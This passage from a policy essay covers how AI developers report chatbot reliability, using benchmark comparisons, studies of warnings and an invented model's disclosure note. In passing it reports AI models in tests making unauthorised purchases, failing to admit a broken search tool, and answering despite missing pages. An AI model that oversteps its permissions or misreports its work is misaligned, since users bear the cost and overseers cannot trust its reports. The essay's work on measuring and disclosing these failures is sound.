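Instructions can also change the difference between models. OpenAI tested models for unintended actions at work, such as unauthorised purchases, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. Without the policy, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, which users get by default, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra still did better, but the policy helped Sol much more.

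Comparisons between companies can also use unequal settings. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step work. Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting on 122 tasks, while Fable ran at maximum effort and was scored on 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that involved a fallback model.

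The exclusion probably doesn't explain Astra's lead. If Fable's average on the 113 tasks was 50, adding nine perfect scores would raise it to 53.7 and adding nine zeros would lower it to 46.3, a change of less than 5.5 points either way. Developers can make this calculation easy by reporting how many tasks they left out and why.

Two correct measures can suggest different amounts of progress. Aigazine reports that between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by 47%, from 1.5% to 0.8%, while the share of responses with a major error fell by 34%, from 8.8% to 5.8%. The first figure is better for marketing, but a user is more likely to care whether the reply they receive contains a major error.

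Scoring on practical tasks can be stricter still. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. A model that got 91% of single attempts right would score about the same if every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent. The five-attempt score is useful to a company that needs consistent answers, but it would be unfair to compare it with another model's accuracy on one attempt.

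Another test, Harvey LAB-AA, gives a piece of legal work zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Work can also fail because it leaves out something the client asked for, so a higher pass rate doesn't by itself show that Astra invented fewer citations.

**Selective reporting.** Even after a buyer allows for the other causes, the developer may have chosen the most flattering results. Reuel and Hardy suggested that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions until their scores improve, which helps their marketing. The changes to OpenAI's launch post made that suspicion reasonable. In one version, OpenAI lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on a difficult mathematics test from 87.8% to 78%, then later raised it to 83%.

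Other changes went against OpenAI's interests. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test, and more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. The evidence fits a hurried launch with poor version control at least as well as a deliberate attempt to mislead. An outsider can't distinguish the two from the final numbers, so the developer should decide on the settings and measures before the test and publish any later changes.

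### Limits of independent testers

Like Vectara, the broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study have an interest in the results of their tests. They produce the journalism that AI assistants summarise, and they compete with those assistants for readers' attention. An outside tester should disclose its funding and any business with the companies it tests.

Testers also depend on those companies for access, which vendors of legal research tools have sometimes refused. Even when a product is public, only the developer has the random sample of conversations that would show how often ordinary users get wrong answers. This is a strong reason to give an external auditor access to that sample instead of relying entirely on public benchmarks.

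Many independent testers connect to a model directly instead of using the chatbot. This lets them test more models and hold conditions constant, but they should describe the result as a test of the model, not the product.

Closed-book tests are also biased towards models that have memorized facts a product could look up. A small model with good search might serve the tenant well but score poorly on AA-Omniscience, while a large model could answer most of the test's questions from memory and still cite the wrong page of her lease. The most useful independent test for a buyer is one that resembles the intended work, even if another test is better known.

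### What each developer and its testers have measured

The table separates developers' own figures from outside results. A dash means the cards and tests described above contain no clear figure for that property, though a newer card might.

| Developer and source | Abstention | Missing facts | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own figures | SimpleQA accuracy and hallucination rates for two GPT-5 versions | Sol failed to admit a broken search tool ten times as often as Astra | — |
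| OpenAI, outside tests | GPT-5.5: reportedly 57% correct and about 37% wrong | — | FACTS: GPT-5 passed 69.6% |
| Anthropic, own figures | Claude Opus 5: net score reportedly 0.49 | Separate results for missing tools, missing context and false premises in Mythos Preview | — |
| Anthropic, outside tests | Claude Opus 5.5: 66% correct and about 18% wrong | Full Fact: Claude gave an outdated payment as current in some answers | FACTS: Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.1% |
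| Google, own figures | — | — | FACTS: Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% |
| Google, outside tests | Gemini 4 Carbon: about 59% correct and 5% wrong | PHANTOMBENCH: Gemini 2.5 Pro treated invented terms as real in 35.0% of replies when asked what they meant | Vectara: Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated in 10.4% of summaries |
| xAI, own figures | — | — | — |
| xAI, outside tests | Grok 4 answered too readily under penalties for mistakes | — | Vectara: Grok 4 hallucinated in more than 10% of summaries |
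| Meta, own figures | — | — | — |
| Meta, outside tests | — | AbstentionBench: the largest Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the smallest | — |

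## Writing the note so that a non-specialist can use it

The tenant won't read a system card to find out whether a chatbot notices missing pages, but she might read one page that gives the results in plain words and suggests what to do about each. The full test tables can go in an appendix for buyers and auditors.

### The order of the page

The note should open with the product, the version and the test date, so a reader whose app shows a different version can stop reading. The results should come next, starting with wrong answers. The rest of the page should cover what the developer did not test, who checked the results, and what has changed since the last version.

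The usable sentences below are for the imaginary lease chatbot.

| Line of the note | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| What we tested, and when | "We test our models extensively." | "In October 2026 we tested this version on 1,000 real questions from tenants." |
| What it gets wrong | "The assistant may make mistakes." | "Of 100 questions, it got 8 wrong." |
| When it declines | "It may not be able to answer everything." | "It said it didn't know the answer to 16 of 100 questions. Safety filters blocked 2 more." |
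| What it does when facts are missing | "Results depend on the quality of your input." | "When a page was missing, it answered anyway in 16 of 100 tests." |
| Whether its sources support it | "Answers come with trusted citations." | "Of 100 citations, 10 did not support the answer. Open the page before you act." |
| What we did not test | "Not suitable for all purposes." | "We did not test handwritten changes to a lease." |
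| Who checked | "Independently verified." | "Two housing advisers, whom we paid, marked the answers about uploaded leases." |
| What changed | "Now more accurate than ever." | "Since June, wrong answers to the same questions have fallen from 11 to 8 in 100." |

Vague warnings are common in real products. Google's help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that the apps "may sometimes produce inaccurate, offensive, or inappropriate information", which would be true whether one answer in a thousand was wrong or one in three. The page is more useful where it says specifically that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources. That warning would be a good line in a note if it also gave a rate and suggested a way to check.

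If the developer has no result for a line, it should keep the line and write "We did not test this". Otherwise readers may assume there was no problem to report.

The note should also state how often errors occur separately from how serious their consequences could be. *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information* reports that participants in focus groups on Australian medicine leaflets often confused how likely a side effect was with how severe it would be. A tenant could make the same mistake when reading "serious errors are rare". It would be clearer to say in one sentence that 8 answers in 100 were wrong and in another that a wrong notice period could cost her months of rent.

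### A complete note for an invented model

Tarn Chat is an invented general-purpose chatbot, and every number and date in its note is invented too.

| Tarn Chat 3.1 (invented numbers) | Result | What you can do |
|---|---|---|
| What we tested, and when | Version 3.1, in English, at its default settings except where we say otherwise, 5–16 October 2026. Chance could move the everyday figure below by about 1 in 100 and the others by up to 5. | Check that your app shows version 3.1. |
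| What it gets wrong | Of 100 hard questions, 52 right, 13 wrong, 35 declined. It had no search, and we chose questions that other models often get wrong. When it did answer, 1 answer in 5 was wrong. Of 100 everyday questions, with search on, it got 5 wrong. | Keep search on. Check names, dates and amounts. |
| When it declines | It said it didn't know the answer to 35 of the 100 hard questions. When we pressed it to guess, it got 9 right and 26 wrong. Safety filters blocked none. | Don't press it for a guess. Look elsewhere. |
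| What it does when a file or page is missing | Of 100 requests about a missing file or page, it noticed the gap in 85 and answered anyway in 15. Of 100 complete files, it wrongly reported a gap in 4. | Count the pages after you upload a file. |
| Whether its sources support it | Of 100 claims about an uploaded file, 72 had a citation that supported them, 8 had a citation that did not, and 20 had no citation. | Open the cited page. Treat a claim without a citation as unchecked. |
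| What we did not test | Other languages, handwriting, voice, and rules that changed after September 2026. | Don't apply these figures to those uses. |
| Who checked | Our staff ran the tests. An outside firm, which we paid, marked 200 of the hard-question answers again and agreed with us on 190. | See the appendix for methods and sample questions. |
| What changed | Since version 3.0, on the same hard questions: right answers fell from 55 to 52, wrong answers fell from 18 to 13, and declined questions rose from 27 to 35. Correction, 9 November: Tarn missed 15 gaps in 100, not 11. We had left out scanned files. | If you relied on the old figure, check scanned files again. |

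The developer asked Tarn 1,000 closed-book questions. Tarn got 520 right and 130 wrong, and declined 350. The front page gives the error rate among attempts, 130 out of 650, as "1 answer in 5". The AA hallucination rate, 130 out of 480 or 27%, belongs in the appendix with its formula, because few tenants would guess that it is a share of the questions Tarn either got wrong or declined.

A developer could truthfully advertise that version 3.1 gives 28% fewer wrong answers than 3.0. The note also states that version 3.1 gives slightly fewer right answers, which matters to someone who has no other source.

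### The drug facts box

Medicine has better tested the idea of printing test results on a single page for the public. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth Medical School, designed a "drug facts box", a table with numbers for a drug's benefits and harms. Dartmouth Medical School (2007) reported that people who tried an early version found it easy to understand, and that most thought it should be mandatory in drug advertisements.

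Schwartz and Woloshin then ran two randomized trials, published in 2009. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, 231 adults took part in a trial on heartburn drugs and 219 in one on cardiovascular drugs. All received printed advertisements for two drugs, some with the conventional summary and some with a facts box, and answered questions by post.

In the cardiovascular trial, 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it, Dartmouth Medicine reports. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. The box also improved decisions. According to the researchers, quoted by HCPLive, "most control participants made the wrong choice", while most people with the box made the right one.

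These differences are large partly because the conventional advertisements left out the numbers that readers were asked to identify. But a chatbot with a one-line warning leaves its users in much the same position. The trials are good evidence that ordinary readers can use a table of numbers, and that many guess far too high without numbers.

The Australian focus groups suggest why a company might prefer to leave the numbers out. Participants acknowledged that a medicine's benefit seemed larger without a figure. One thought the leaflet shouldn't print the percentage, because without it readers might imagine 20% instead of 3%.

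A facts box can also report that a product does little good. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces the box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box reports no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. A reliability note should report a chatbot's failed tests just as directly.

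The comparison with medicine is limited because researchers gave the participants the box and asked them about it, while a chatbot user may never open the note. The participants were also choosing between two drugs, which is closer to the housing charity's choice of a product than to the tenant's decision about one answer. There seems to be no similar trial of a reliability note for AI.

### Counts, percentages and charts

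The Tarn note uses counts out of 100, but the evidence for counts over percentages is modest. In *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023) randomly gave each of 227 people in Berlin one of three fact boxes about antibiotics for acute bronchitis, which used counts, percentages or bar charts. Participants understood all three about equally well.

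Less educated participants were worse than others at giving the exact figures from percentages, but not from counts. The paper is inconsistent on whether they also did worse with charts. This group had only 37 people, split across the three formats, and the researchers thought the differences were probably too small to matter in practice. They also mention a preliminary study in which readers barely understood counts and preferred percentages.

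Counts are still sensible because the writer has to state what the number is out of. "Of 100 hard questions, 13 wrong" is harder to misread than "a 13% hallucination rate". The note should use the same base throughout, since 13 in 100 and 5 in 100 are easier to compare than 1 in 8 and 1 in 20. For errors rarer than 1 in 100, the whole line can switch to a base of 1,000.

### Whether warnings change what people do

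Most chatbots have a short general warning instead of a note, and trials have found that these warnings have little effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026), Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu gave 186 medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, the student read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not see it.

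The result is weaker than the title suggests. Students in both groups rarely followed the advice, so the warning had little to prevent. The margin of error was also wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change.

A more detailed warning can reduce trust without helping people decide when to use a chatbot. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the standard warning quoted in the title or a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples from health conversations. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.13 with the standard warning and 2.73 with the cards. Cards specifically about health risks reduced trust further, while explanations of how the models work had no clear effect.

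People who saw the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot than people who saw the standard warning. They averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 for the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The cards did seem to help people who already knew more about AI, who were more confident than similar people who saw the warning. The cards also moved people towards ordinary search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

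Zhou and colleagues measured opinions, so their results don't show whether anyone would have checked an answer. The cards described kinds of failure but gave no failure rates, so a note with rates might work differently. The researchers also mention a review of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages worked better when they told people how to respond. That finding is the reason for the right-hand column in the Tarn note.

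Warnings sometimes improve decisions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult questions, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Below the advice, some participants saw a request to verify it and adapt it to their problem. On the logic questions, these participants rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those who didn't see the request, and followed good advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%. The improvement was statistically significant only on a measure that combined the two.

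The same sentence did not significantly improve results on that measure when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, and it did not significantly raise the accuracy of final answers in either task. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a sentence they see under every answer. Changing its placement may not solve this. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study, found no significant effect of placement, and some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

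Showing uncertainty within the answer has had mixed results. When Bo and colleagues highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, people rejected bad advice on logic questions more often, but they may also have followed good advice less often. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that many people checked answers to medical questions even when no uncertainty was shown, perhaps because the links and search tools were prominent. Some people who saw a certainty score complained that they didn't know where it came from, so any displayed score needs a short explanation.

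In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) raises the possibility that a screen that only signals that an answer has sources could falsely reassure people. If so, a citation rate in a note would matter most for products that display their sources prominently.

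Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Specific information looks more promising. In one set of experiments across three kinds of task, people detected more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. This is the best support for how a reliability note is meant to work, though the evidence is still limited.

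It also suggests putting each line of the note where the risk arises. The tenant is more likely to count her pages if "it misses 15 gaps in 100" appears beside the upload button than if she has to look for it in a help menu.

### The case against mandatory disclosure

Critics of mandatory disclosure can point out that a note protects the tenant only if she sees it, reads it, understands it, remembers it and acts on it. If 20% of users open the note, half of them understand the line about missing pages, and half of those count their pages, the line protects 5% of users. People also see similar notices in almost every app they use, which leaves less attention for each new one.

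A company may also rely on disclosure to protect it from liability, though Blanchard and colleagues think that protection is limited. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have similarly sanctioned lawyers who filed invented citations, treating the filings as a failure to check.

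By May 2026, one public database had listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome. The count shows that many lawyers did not check their citations, though it can't show how many others did because of a warning.

These are good arguments against relying on notices to protect individual users. They are weaker against a note with figures, because the housing charity can use it to choose a product even if no tenant reads it. Having to publish a figure for missing pages may also encourage a developer to fix the problem. If the developer can make the chatbot count pages automatically, it should do that first and then report the errors that remain.

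### When to update the note

A developer should update the note when it changes the model or any of the other test conditions listed earlier. It has to repeat only the tests that the change could affect. For example, a new file reader could affect the lines on missing pages and citations, but not the answers from memory. The developer should mark each affected result as out of date until it has a new one.

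The GPT-6 Astra system card is a useful example of how to record changes. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and put a change log at the top, with entries dated 9, 22 and 29 September. The log covers changes in wording as well as results. In one entry, OpenAI says it removed a chart to reduce confusion. In another, it says it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

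The most important entry for a reliability note is the one dated 22 September, which corrects Astra's scores on HealthBench, the health tests that OpenAI had misconfigured. The company repeated the notice above the scores, so a reader who goes straight to the health section will also see the correction.

But neither notice gives the old scores or explains what the misconfiguration was. The card now lists 64.7 for Astra on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital that had already compared the two models can't tell from the log whether the correction made Astra's lead larger or smaller. A complete entry has the old value, the new value and the reason:

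| Date (invented) | Type of change | Old | New | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2026 | Correction | 11 of 100 gaps missed | 15 of 100 | The first count left out 50 scanned files |
| 23 November 2026 | Change to the product | 15 of 100 gaps missed | No current result | New file reader; retest due by 7 December |
| 7 December 2026 | New result | No current result | 6 of 100 gaps missed | Retest with the new file reader on the same 200 requests |

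A correction has to be clearly labelled as one, because Tarn had been missing 15 gaps in 100 all along and didn't get worse on 9 November. People who uploaded scans before that date therefore also need to know. The developer should contact the companies that build on Tarn, since they may have copied the old figure into their own notes.

Old results for other products need dates as well. OpenAI warns that the Astra card's scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the scores it published at launch. "Better than version 3.0" is ambiguous if the developer updated version 3.0 after testing it. Even when nothing has changed, the note should carry an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, because the questions and the facts behind them can go out of date.

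### Objections from developers

Companies can game the figures, and some developers will object that they will. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers can raise a HealthBench score without being more useful, because they have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. To adjust for length, it subtracts 1.47 points from a HealthBench Professional score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7.

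A note can make gaming harder by reporting each result alongside another that would get worse if the developer gamed the first. If Tarn declined every question, it would avoid its 13 wrong answers but also lose its 52 right ones. If it always reported a gap, it would raise a false alarm on every complete file. These pairs won't expose a developer who chose easy questions or trained the model on the test. Buyers need an outside checker with private questions for that.

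A second worry is that rivals will quote the figures unfairly, for example by advertising that "Tarn gets one answer in five wrong" without saying that the questions were hard and search was off. A caveat in the note won't prevent this, but it makes the omission easy to prove. The figure for everyday questions is a better defence, because journalists and buyers can reply that Tarn got only 5 in 100 of those wrong.

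The first developer to disclose its errors is still at a disadvantage. A developer that reports 13 wrong answers may look worse than a rival that reports nothing, even if the rival's product gives twice as many. Buyers can reduce the disadvantage by requiring every company that bids for a contract to fill in the same lines, and by treating a blank as a reason to run their own test.

The strongest objection is that a single number is misleading when a model has many uses. Tarn's own results range from 5 to 13 wrong answers per 100, depending on the questions and whether search is on. Results also depend on how people use a model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models, which are now old, identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time by themselves. A hospital that saw only that figure would expect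 far too much, because people using the models identified relevant conditions less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used their usual resources.

This is a reason to publish several numbers and say what use each one covers. If the developer of Tarn thinks that questions about leases are easier or harder than the rest, it can test 200 of them and add a line for tenants to the note.
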